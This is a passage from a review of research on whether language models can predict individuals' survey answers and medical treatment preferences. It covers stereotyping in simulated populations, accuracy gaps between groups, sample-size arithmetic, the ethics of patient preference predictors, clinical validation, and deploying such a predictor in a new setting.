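Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly a person's group determines the prediction. They used a statistic called eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = (variation between group averages) / (total variation)

It is 0 if every group has the same average answer and 1 if everyone within a group answers alike. Their stereotyping index is the difference between the model's value and the real one:

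stereotyping index = η²(model) − η²(people)

Suppose three liberals answer a question with 1, 2 and 3, and three conservatives answer it with 2, 3 and 4. Politics explains 27 percent of the variation in their answers. If a model predicts 2 for every liberal and 3 for every conservative, politics explains all of the variation in its predictions, and the index is 0.73.

The index was positive for nearly every combination of model and prompt. In the most striking case, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. Across seven political categories, the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranged from 13 to 24 percent. On whether the government or individuals should provide for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, but Claude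 Sonnet 4.6's predictions differed by 74 points. A more capable model did not solve the problem. When the models gave a probability for each answer, Sonnet 4.6 had a higher typical index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys.

A high index does not necessarily mean the predictions for individuals are bad. In the example with six people, the model got both group averages exactly right. Someone who knows only people's politics often can't do better than predict the same answer for everyone in a political group, which pushes the index towards 1. But the predictions can mislead people who treat them as a simulated population and read group differences from them. In 28 percent of the comparisons between groups on the World Values Survey, Sonnet 4.6's predictions showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 or less.

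The finding covers only demographic prompts. Chen and colleagues say that richer personas or fine-tuning could change the results, and offer their test as a way to check.

### Whether richer personas narrow the gaps

The interview study can answer part of that question because it used both thin and rich personas for the same people. Park and colleagues measured the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups on the General Social Survey.

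| Groups defined by | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The gap by ideology shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 points with the combined persona. It was 6.9 points with the interview alone, not a detectable improvement, and 4.5 points with survey answers alone, so the survey answers probably account for most of the reduction. Gender gaps were below one point throughout. The racial gap was 1.8 points larger with the interview alone than with demographic facts, but it did not exceed 3.6 points with any persona.

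The remaining gap of 5.2 points may reflect differences in how consistently people answer, since some groups repeat their own answers less often than others. But the equal totals do not prove this, because the groups that were hardest to predict may not be the ones that changed their answers most. A tester can check by subtracting each group's accuracy from its retest agreement and comparing the differences.

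Park and colleagues also tested directly for stereotyping. They compared each prediction with the person's real answer and with a prediction based on five facts: age, gender, race, ideology and party. When the persona was a short self-description the participant had written, the predictions matched the five-fact prediction more often than the real answer, by 15.6 points. When the persona used the interview and survey answers, the predictions matched the real answer more often, by 3.6 points.

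Even with rich personas, the model produced group differences in the five experiments that the participants did not show. Park and colleagues checked 30 comparisons, such as whether an experiment affected men and women differently. The participants showed two clear differences, about as many as chance would produce. The simulations with the combined persona showed 12, and in 11 of those cases the participants showed no clear difference.

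In their 19 follow-up studies of digital twins, Peng and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, even though every twin had its person's answers to over 500 questions. They calculated an accuracy score for each participant, trained a statistical model to predict it from demographic characteristics, and varied one characteristic at a time. This analysis was exploratory, and it does not show whether lower accuracy came from poorer predictions or from people answering less consistently.

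The advantage for moderates may come partly from how accuracy was scored. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between each twin's answer and the person's, and the twins' answers varied too little, so a twin could score well for someone who answers near the middle while knowing little about them. The education result is harder to explain this way. It seems to conflict with the small education gap in the interview study, but the personas in that study contained answers to closely related questions, while the follow-up studies covered new topics. Rich personas may improve predictions for less-educated people most when they include information relevant to the question.

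### Country averages and individuals in Europe

A model can also learn what is typical of a country without learning anything about the individuals in it. Wang (2026) tested this in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 people from each of 30 countries. Two small open models received demographic profiles in English.

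When the profile included only gender, age and birth year, the model's country averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real averages. Adding the name of the country raised this to 0.52. Adding up to 16 more kinds of information, such as education, income and political orientation, did not consistently improve it. Within countries, the typical correlation between predicted and real answers was at most 0.03. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the profiles contained usable information about individuals.

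A model can predict a country's average answers well without distinguishing well between individuals there. Wang calculated how well the model reproduced each country's pattern of average answers across the 42 questions. The correlation was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel, but the model distinguished individuals slightly better in Israel, where the correlation was 0.08, than in Switzerland, where it was 0.01. Taking the mean of a country's neighbours predicted its averages better than the model did, with a typical error of 5.6 percent of the scale against the model's 18 percent.

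Wang's models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and larger ones may contain more information about each country. The personas also had little detail. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used much more detailed ones from a long-running German household panel. They gave three open models up to 766 of a person's answers, in the original German, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best accuracy for their 500 people was 78.8 percent, with partial credit for near misses, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. One model's accuracy was 65 to 66 percent with no personal information and 76 percent with the full record.

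That correlation is three times the figure in the American follow-up studies, but the questions were very different. Only about seven of the 183 were about attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others were about work, housing, income or migration, where one fact often implies another. The result shows that rich personas can work outside the United States and in another language, but it is weak evidence about preferences. The panel includes migrants and refugees, and the headline figures do not show whether the predictions worked as well for them.

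*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* studies questions closer to preferences and expectations, using personas built from about 175 survey answers for people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. A small open model predicted how likely people thought they were to work full-time after age 63. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with people's actual answers when it was given demographic facts, and 0.28 when it was given the survey answers. A random forest trained on other people's answers to that question reached 0.44. These figures combine the three countries, so a failure in one could go unnoticed.

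Training a model on survey results for population groups may improve its estimates of how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on published results for groups in about 40 countries. It predicts how far a group, such as women over 60, departs from the national result. On 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, the model got the direction right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a simple statistical model. The test surveys were new editions of surveys in the training data, and general-purpose models were more accurate on questions with unfamiliar wording. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released the model or its data. The model also predicts only group results, so it could correct the average for women over 60 but could not show which of those women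 differ from that average.

### Other languages and people with little written record

Wang cites several earlier studies in which language models' answers were closest to those of Western and English-speaking populations. In one of them, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary regressions predicted life satisfaction in 64 countries better than four language models did. These studies give reason to expect worse predictions for other populations, but they mostly used personas with little detail, so they could not show what a long interview would add.

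Prompt language and country are separate variables. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that their results are a lower bound for similar methods in English, because the models saw more English in training. They did not test this, and an American panel would also differ from their German one in its people and questions. Wang used English for every country, and Park and colleagues interviewed everyone in English. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher could interview bilingual people, translate each transcript, and predict the same answers from both versions. The result would need a further test among people who speak only one language, since they may differ from bilingual people in schooling and outlook.

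Most people have written little that a model could have been trained on, but some belong to groups that others have written about at length. The training data may include a good deal about how retired teachers in Ohio tend to vote and very little about herders who speak a language with few books or websites. Predictions about the herders therefore depend more on the persona and on data about other people.

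A good test would recruit people from well-documented and poorly documented groups, interview them all at equal length, and score predictions made with no persona, with demographic facts, and with the full interview. If the full interview closes the accuracy gap between the groups, the lack of written material about a group matters little once its members have been interviewed. If the gap remains, the model may be misinterpreting what people in the poorly documented groups say.

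### When the same question measures different things

Comparing groups also assumes that a question works the same way in each of them. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. It holds if people with the same underlying attitude have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A simple way to express it is

answer = a + b × attitude + noise

where a is the answer's starting level and b is how strongly the attitude affects it. If b is equal in two cultures, researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things. To compare average attitudes, they need a to be equal as well.

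Suppose people in two countries trust their police equally, at 6 on a ten-point scale, but politeness adds a point to everyone's answer in the second country. A predictor that gives 6 for the first country and 7 for the second is right about the answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that people in the second country trust their police more. Whether the predictor has failed depends on whether it is meant to predict people's answers, as a pollster might want, or their actual trust, as a government might want when looking for where trust is lowest.

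The politeness effect can also inflate a score for individual fidelity. If a tester subtracts the average of both countries, 6.5, everyone in the polite country has a positive deviation, and a predictor given only people's nationality will appear to predict individual differences. The tester should instead subtract the item mean of each person's own country, which removes differences in *a* but not in meaning. If "most people can be trusted" makes one population think of neighbours and another of strangers, no subtraction will make their answers comparable. Researchers can check for this by asking people to explain their answers, or by having both populations rate the same fictional case, such as a police force that comes quickly but takes bribes.

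People and language models can also interpret a question differently. Most of Wang's prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers, such as 1 to 5. On some questions a low number meant strong agreement, but the model apparently treated the scale as running the other way. On the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, it ranked countries almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.82. Ten of the 11 questions with reversed rankings had scales that ran against the direction of the question. In a follow-up experiment on 22 questions, Wang largely removed the problem by naming the ends of the scale in words. A tester could easily have mistaken the original result for a lack of information about these countries.

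### How many people a group comparison needs

A test that is large enough for everyone together can be far too small for its groups. Suppose a tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two groups, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If accuracy is near 70 percent, the number of independent answers needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 1,320

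The number 1.96 comes from the chosen risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the chosen risk of missing a real difference. Detecting a difference half as large, 2.5 points, would require four times as many answers.

Answers from one person are not independent, because a predictor that misjudges Joan on one question is more likely to misjudge her on the next. If each person gives k answers and the within-person correlation of the errors is ρ, then

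people per group = n × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] / k

If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation is 0.05, the term in brackets is 1.95 and the tester needs about 130 people in each group. As the table shows, each additional question reduces the number of people needed by less than the one before.

| Within-person correlation | People per group, 20 answers each | People per group, 100 answers each |
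|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 129 | 79 |
| 0.20 | 317 | 275 |

Small groups rarely reach these numbers unless a study specifically recruits from them. People without a high school degree made up 2.3 percent of the interview study's sample, and at that rate a study would have to recruit about 5,700 people to include 130 of them. It is cheaper to recruit extra people from the small group and reweight the results when calculating an overall score.

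If a predictor is equally accurate for six groups of 130 people, the best and worst measured accuracies will still typically differ by about 3 points, so a report that gives only the largest gap will make any predictor look somewhat unequal. The tester can shuffle the group labels among people many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. Finding no significant gap doesn't prove that the accuracies are equal, because with 130 people per group, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of up to about 3.5 points in either direction.

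### What unequal accuracy would mean morally

Suppose a city uses predicted preferences to plan its services, and the predictions are right for 75 percent of established residents but only 60 percent of recent immigrants. One view is that this is unjust in itself, because the city owes its residents equal consideration, and residents whose preferences are predicted less accurately have less influence over what it does.

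A common objection is that the city could equalize accuracy by making its predictions worse for established residents, which would help nobody. This objection is strong when a prediction affects only the person it describes, as when a library suggests books. It is weaker when groups compete for the same budget, because better predictions for established residents can direct money away from immigrants and leave them worse off.

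Others would give priority to the people whose preferences are predicted least accurately. They would spend the next round of interviews on immigrants even if the same money could raise average accuracy more elsewhere. People disagree about how far to take this, since a very small gain for one group might require giving up a large gain for everyone else.

On a third view, accuracy matters morally only because errors do harm. A 2-point gap in predicting who wants help with housing might matter, even though a 15-point gap in predicting favourite colours for bus seats hardly does. This view explains why the direction of errors is important, but someone has to decide how bad each error is, and the groups may disagree.

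Evaluators can also compare how each group fares with the predictor and without it. If city staff guess immigrants' wishes correctly only half the time, a predictor that is right 60 percent of the time is an improvement for immigrants. But the staff may know so little because of past neglect, and the city could often just ask people. The cause of the gap between groups also matters. If immigrants' answers are harder to predict because the developer interviewed few of them, the developer can fix the problem and is arguably responsible for it. If their views are still changing as they settle in, a better predictor may not close the gap.

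Anyone who wants a predictor to perform equally well across groups has to choose which measure of performance to equalize. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another support a proposal, and a predictor correctly identifies 80 percent of supporters and 80 percent of opponents in each. Its accuracy and error rates are the same for both groups, but its predictions of support are right 94 percent of the time in the first group and 80 percent in the second. When a preference is more common in one group than another, an imperfect predictor generally can't be equal on all of these measures.

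Stereotyping can be objectionable even if its predictions are equally accurate for every group. Joan might reasonably resent a city that assumed she supported the library tax because her neighbours did. On this view, people have a claim to be judged on what they themselves have said and done. The usual reply is that every prediction relies on patterns in other people's behaviour, including a prediction from a two-hour interview. But predicting from an interview means using those patterns to interpret Joan's own words, while predicting from a demographic table means using them in place of her words. Someone who cares about that difference might prefer the interview even where the table was slightly more accurate.

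## Medical and moral choices made for someone else

Suppose a severe stroke leaves Joan unable to speak or follow a conversation. A ventilator could keep her alive, but she would probably never live on her own again. Her daughter has to tell the doctors what Joan would want. If Joan never recovers, nobody can check a prediction of what she would want against her own answer.

In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked decision-making capacity, the ability to make their own treatment decisions, when a key decision was due. They describe a widely accepted order for deciding on a patient's behalf. The patient's own earlier instructions come first, ideally from an advance directive, a document about future care. Without such instructions, the surrogate (the person deciding for the patient,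 usually a relative) should choose as the patient would have chosen, which is known as substituted judgement. If nobody knows the patient well enough for that, the surrogate should choose what would benefit the patient most. A preference predictor is meant to help with substituted judgement.

### Predicting from similar people and from the patient's own records

The idea of predicting patients' choices statistically goes back to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it into the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. They proposed surveying a large number of people about themselves and the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would learn how treatment choices vary with age, religion, education and other characteristics, and then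 estimate how likely someone like Joan would be to want the ventilator.

Rid and Wendler suggested three ways for a hospital to use the estimate. It could be something for doctors and family to discuss, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The accuracy needed depends on how the hospital uses the estimate, because Joan's daughter could easily set aside a wrong prediction in a discussion but would have to argue against a strong default.

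This predictor would give the same estimate for everyone with the same characteristics. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the individual patient. Joan's version could learn from her emails, her medical records, her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, and her choices in a game about medical trade-offs. It would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to decide for her. For example, she might care more about her daughter having the final say than about the ventilator.

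The personalized predictor is still mostly a proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

### How often surrogates are right

The usual benchmark is the accuracy of human surrogates, taken from David Shalowitz and colleagues' review of 16 studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 predictions, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

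Surrogates' 68 percent accuracy is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing at random between two options. Earp and colleagues' original proposal therefore sets the bar too low when it describes surrogates as performing close to chance and concludes that a predictor would need to be only somewhat better than that.

The 68 percent figure should also be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, a survey of 1,430 people in Switzerland aged 58 and over, 58.6 percent wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 92.2 percent would forgo life-prolonging treatment that carried a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. That rule would therefore be right about 59 percent of the time on the first question and 92 percent on the second. A surrogate who was right 68 percent of the time would do better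 than the rule on resuscitation but far worse on the other question. A useful test would score the predictor, the surrogates and the most common answer on the same scenarios.

### The first tests of predictors

Earp and colleagues cite a prototype by Georg Starke and colleagues, described in *NEJM AI*, that was right up to 70.6 percent of the time and used somewhat different machine-learning methods from the proposed language model. If people had split as evenly on its test questions as they did on the Swiss resuscitation question, this would be 12 percentage points better than always predicting "yes". However, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* weighted the answers from the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2 percent wanted resuscitation, which would reduce the advantage to 5 points.

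A small test of 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, reported in August 2026, produced a much higher figure. A predictor trained on dilemmas correctly predicted 81.7 percent of patients' choices, compared with 55.0 percent for surrogates without its help. Both percentages would fit five choices per pair, in which case the predictor got 49 of 60 right and the surrogates got 33.

These 60 choices are equivalent to about 33 independent ones after the earlier correction for several answers from one person, with five choices per patient and a within-person correlation of 0.2. The approximate 95 percent ranges are then 69 to 95 percent for the predictor and 38 to 72 percent for the surrogates. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the range for the predictor's advantage is 5 to 48 points. These ranges are probably too narrow because there are so few patients.

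The result is therefore encouraging, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. These surrogates were also 13 points less accurate than the 68 percent average in the 2006 review. That could be due to chance, since their range includes 68 percent, or the choices may have been unusually hard for relatives to predict. If the surrogates had matched the average, the predictor's lead would have been about 14 points instead of 27.

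Twelve pairs also leave many kinds of patient untested. A group that makes up 5 percent of patients, such as members of a small religious community, would be missing from 54 percent of random samples of 12 (0.95¹² = 0.54). A group that makes up 10 percent would be missing from 28 percent. Even when a group is present, one or two people cannot show how well the predictor works for it. The design also excludes patients who have no relative or friend to take part, although they may need a predictor most. Five choices per person can cover only a few hospital decisions, which range from feeding tubes and dialysis to amputation and psychiatric drugs.

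Other early results measure whether people agree with a system's decisions. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 participants agreed with over 80 percent of the resuscitation decisions made by an agent for planning future care. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from Singapore, reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype. If people see the system's decision before giving their own, a plausible recommendation can persuade them, which makes agreement easier to achieve than a correct prediction. Researchers can avoid this by recording each participant's choice first.

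### Cancer and kidney patients who were simulated

Two studies used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few features. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received a patient's answers to 28 questions and predicted the answers to the other 20.

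GPT-4 was right 70.5 percent of the time. When the team varied the number of example answers, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five, barely better than a coin toss, to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues call the result comparable to surrogates' accuracy, but no surrogates answered these questions, and the answers GPT-4 predicted did not come from living patients.

In a follow-up from May 2026, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describe earlier work with about 70 percent accuracy as predicting average choices from homogeneous preferences. If everyone has the same preferences, a test cannot show whether a model can tell one patient from another. They therefore created 605 synthetic patients with varied preferences, based on a study of kidney transplants. The options differed in how long the kidney would work normally, how long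 it would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for it. As in the hotel study, the choice model gives each option a score, V, based on its features. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing kidney A over kidney B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Each synthetic patient had her own weights for the three features, drawn at random from a range estimated from real patients. GPT-4 predicted one held-out choice per patient. It was right 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one of the patient's other choices and 80.0 percent after seeing five.

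The gain of 4.5 points suggests that GPT-4 learned something from the extra choices. The rest of its accuracy is harder to interpret, because most people prefer a kidney that works longer and arrives sooner, and GPT-4 was not tested without examples. The synthetic patients were also simpler than real ones. Each followed a fixed formula with some randomness added, so none could misunderstand a question, refuse a transplant on religious grounds or change their mind after talking to a spouse.

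### Learning whom a person would give a kidney to

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used choices made by 132 real people. Each person considered 40 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers gave eight language models 20 of each person's choices and had them predict the other 20. For each person, they also fitted a separate decision tree and small neural network to the same 20 choices.

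| Predictor | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 of the person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Average of all eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

Four of the language models improved with the examples and four got worse. The neural network's result shows that the 20 choices contained plenty of useful information, which the language models mostly failed to use.

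Much of that information was not specific to the person, however. In another part of the study, Dickerson and colleagues pooled the first 30 choices from each of the 132 people, fitted the same two kinds of model to them, and predicted everyone's last ten choices. Without any information about who was choosing, the tree was right 77.6 percent of the time and the network 76.6 percent. The test questions were different, so the comparison with the models fitted to each person is rough, but it suggests that most of the accuracy came from priorities that people share. Fitting a model to each person seems to have added about six points for the network and nothing for the tree.

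The language models did not reflect those shared priorities well. Several gave less weight to dependents than people did, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favored patients with fewer dependents. Fine-tuning on the pooled choices raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0 to 76.7 percent, making it about as accurate as the pooled tree and network.

All eight language models are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost six points from the examples, so current models might gain more. For now, the study supports dividing the work when choices depend on a few measurable features. A language model could explain the choices and record the answers, and a small statistical model could make the prediction.

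When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, they did so far more often than the language models did. Fine-tuned models flipped the coin more often, but over 60 percent of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed over 75 percent of the person's own flips. This matters in a hospital because a daughter who hears that Joan would have been torn may decide differently from one who hears only "no ventilator". Boerstler and colleagues found that people often reverse close choices of this kind, so a definite prediction can hide uncertainty.

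### Testing without the patient's answer

Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can fully confirm a prediction about an incapacitated patient. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she cannot answer now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she will never be able to. If she recovers, illness may have changed her, so her answer then may differ from the one she would have given before. They argue that these problems affect human surrogates just as much, and that researchers should therefore compare all available methods on the best substitute tests.

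Three ways have been proposed to test predictions of what incapacitated patients would want. Researchers can give healthy people hypothetical scenarios, as in the studies of surrogates. They can question people who are close to losing capacity and compare the answers with predictions based on earlier data. They can also question patients who recover, but this sample is biased because it includes only survivors, who often owe their survival to the treatment in question. They may be more grateful for it than those who died or remained severely disabled would have been.

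Using a test on healthy volunteers to support a prediction about Joan requires several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor can forecast volunteers' answers to written scenarios | It may know only the common answer | Held-out people and scenarios, with the common answer and surrogates as baselines |
| The answers reflect an understanding of the treatment | People may overestimate its benefits | The same questions before and after people learn the facts |
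| People can foresee what they would want when ill | They may adapt to disability, or find it worse than expected | Repeated interviews with people as they become ill |
| The volunteers resemble the patients | Intensive care patients may be older, poorer or more religious | Tests on people with serious illnesses, including those without relatives |
| The scenarios resemble the real decision | Real prognoses are uncertain and change from day to day | Scenarios based on recent cases, with the information doctors had at the time |
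| The hospital has the same information about the patient | It may have no interview and only a few old records | A test using only what staff could gather in a few hours |

The Swiss resuscitation study already provides evidence against the assumption about understanding. Only 9.3 percent of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. After adjustment for social, regional and health factors, those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely not to want resuscitation. The study did not give people the facts and ask again, so it cannot show how many would change their minds. But a predictor that perfectly matched the survey answers might still recommend resuscitation for many people who would refuse it if they knew the odds.

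A weak link reduces the value of a good test result. Let a be the share of scenario answers that the predictor gets right, and let b be the share of those answers that match what people would want in the real situation. For a choice between two options, if the two kinds of error are independent,

accuracy in the real situation = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If b were 80 percent, a predictor with 81.7 percent accuracy in the test would be right about 69 percent of the time in reality. Surrogates with 68 percent accuracy would fall to 61 percent, so the predictor's lead would shrink from 14 points to 8. The true value of b is unknown, and the errors may not be independent. For example, a daughter who has seen Joan cope with illness might expect her to adapt to disability better than Joan herself expects. The daughter would score badly in a test that uses Joan's answers as the standard, but might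 make the better decision.

### Are personalized predictors unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalized predictors don't help, whether or not a patient's emails and records show what she would want. If the records do show this, her family can read them, and a model only obscures the evidence because fine-tuning on a message discards when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns from other people but may still write in her style, so her family could mistake a guess about people in general for evidence about her.

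Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant passages in the patient's records and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide how much weight to give them.

A search tool largely avoids the danger of a misleading imitation, but the dilemma leaves out cases in which many pieces of evidence each reveal a little. In the kidney study, none of a person's 20 earlier choices settled the next one, but a small network used them together to predict it correctly 82 percent of the time. A relative reading the same 20 choices might struggle to work out how the person weighed age against dependents. This defence applies best to predictors that use choices people made to inform the prediction. There is much less evidence that years of emails and shopping records contain enough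 hints about a person's wishes on ventilators to be worth combining.

The two sides also disagree about the interview study by Park and colleagues. Earp and colleagues cite its accuracy of about 85 percent as a reason to expect success in medicine, after suitable research. Marchegiani, who gives the figure as 84 percent, replies that those simulations had a full interview in the prompt, whereas a patient's whole digital record would not fit there and fine-tuning on it would probably work less well. The figure is weaker support than either side suggests, because it measures accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers on a retest, not the percentage of all answers predicted correctly. Interviews also did not help the simulations predict choices in the paid games, so their accuracy on opinion questions is a poor reason to expect accurate predictions of decisions about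 ventilators.

A developer can test Marchegiani's argument by having surrogates predict patients' answers under four randomly assigned conditions: without help, with passages found by a search tool, with a model's prediction, or with both. If the passages alone helped as much as the prediction, a hospital would have little reason to use the predictor.

### Predicting a choice and respecting it

Some critics object to using even a perfectly accurate predictor. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is an act of deciding, not just evidence of what someone would decide. Similarly, an election official could not count a model's prediction as a person's vote, even if the prediction were correct. At a 2025 conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law, one speaker argued that autonomy is valuable partly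 because it lets people live with integrity, not only because it helps them get what they prefer.

These arguments are strongest when the patient has made a decision, or still could. They give doctors a good reason to follow Joan's directive over a prediction that contradicts it. If she left no directive, there is no decision to follow, and her daughter will also have to infer what she would have wanted. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful in such cases, but want at least as much effort put into helping people write directives.

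Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they treat it as a matter of degree, so following a well-founded estimate of Joan's wishes respects her more than ignoring them would. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead defend using predictions to help decide what is in the patient's best interests. On this view, the prediction doesn't have to stand in for Joan's decision, because what she would like is also evidence of what would be good for her. Researchers would then need to show that following predicted preferences makes patients better off, which a match with survey answers cannot establish.

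People can also say in advance whether they want anyone to use a predictor for them if they become incapacitated. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent supported this and 15.2 percent opposed it. A hospital could ask each patient at admission and record the answer, since majority support does not amount to consent from the others.

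The most promising suggestion in the 2026 exchange may be to use the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive that the person then corrects and approves. Earp and colleagues credit other ethicists with this idea. Joan's approval would make the document her own decision, and her corrections would show where the predictor was wrong. But she might accept a draft because it sounded reasonable, so a test should have a random half of participants answer the main questions before seeing the draft.

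### Why clinical validation is never finished

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good test result for a medical model, such as one that predicts heart attacks, applies to a particular place and period. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. Results for a preference predictor may also become outdated because a supplier replaces the language model or a new treatment improves the odds that patients were weighing. This is one reason a hospital would want to check the predictor against some answers from its own patients.

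*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for researchers, warns that people use "validated" inconsistently and may wrongly take it to mean that a model is approved for clinical use. Many models that have undergone some form of validation still perform poorly, particularly in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a predictor gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of wanting a ventilator, about 80 of them should want it. A family told "80 percent" needs the predictor to be well calibrated, and its overall accuracy does not show whether it is.

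TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting standard for clinical prediction models, has a 27-item checklist that includes where the data came from, who took part, how the researchers handled missing data, and how they measured the outcome. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so a poor model can still be reported very well. For a patient preference predictor, the description of the outcome is the most revealing part, because "patient preference" could mean a healthy volunteer's answer to a written scenario, a seriously ill person's answer a week before losing capacity, or a survivor's opinion afterwards. The report should specify which.

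Few clinical models meet high standards, even when doctors can observe the outcome. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, an October 2026 review, examined seven models for peritonitis, an infection that can complicate one type of dialysis. None had been tested prospectively on new patients or studied for its effect on care.

Researchers could study the effect of a preference predictor by randomly assigning some families to receive its predictions. They could measure how distressed the surrogates were, how long decisions took, and whether relatives regretted the decisions months later. Less distress would be a benefit, since many surrogates suffer guilt and doubt for a long time. But it would not show that patients received the care they wanted, because a wrong prediction stated with confidence could comfort a family just as much as a correct one.

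## Deciding whether to use a predictor in a new setting

Suppose a pension fund for school employees in Ohio is considering buying a preference predictor that the seller tested on opinion surveys. The fund wants to estimate how many members would like evening phone hours, choose which retirement-planning course to show each member first, and guess whether members who have not returned their forms want their pensions as monthly payments for life or as a lump sum. It could reasonably buy the predictor for one of these uses and reject it for another.

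### Comparing the new setting with the tested ones

The fund can start by listing how its setting differs from the seller's tests.

| | Seller's tests | Pension fund | What to check locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | American adults on survey panels | School employees, many near retirement | Accuracy for older members and people who avoid surveys |
| Questions | Opinions on public issues | Choices about services and money | Whether the persona says anything relevant |
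| Persona | Long interview and survey answers | Employment record and a short form | Accuracy with the thinner persona |
| Stakes | None | Up to a lifetime's income | Real choices as well as stated ones |
| Model | A version from last year | Whatever the supplier runs now | The current version |

The guarantee for new domains does not cover pension choices if the seller's tests could never have included them, no matter how many surveys the seller ran.

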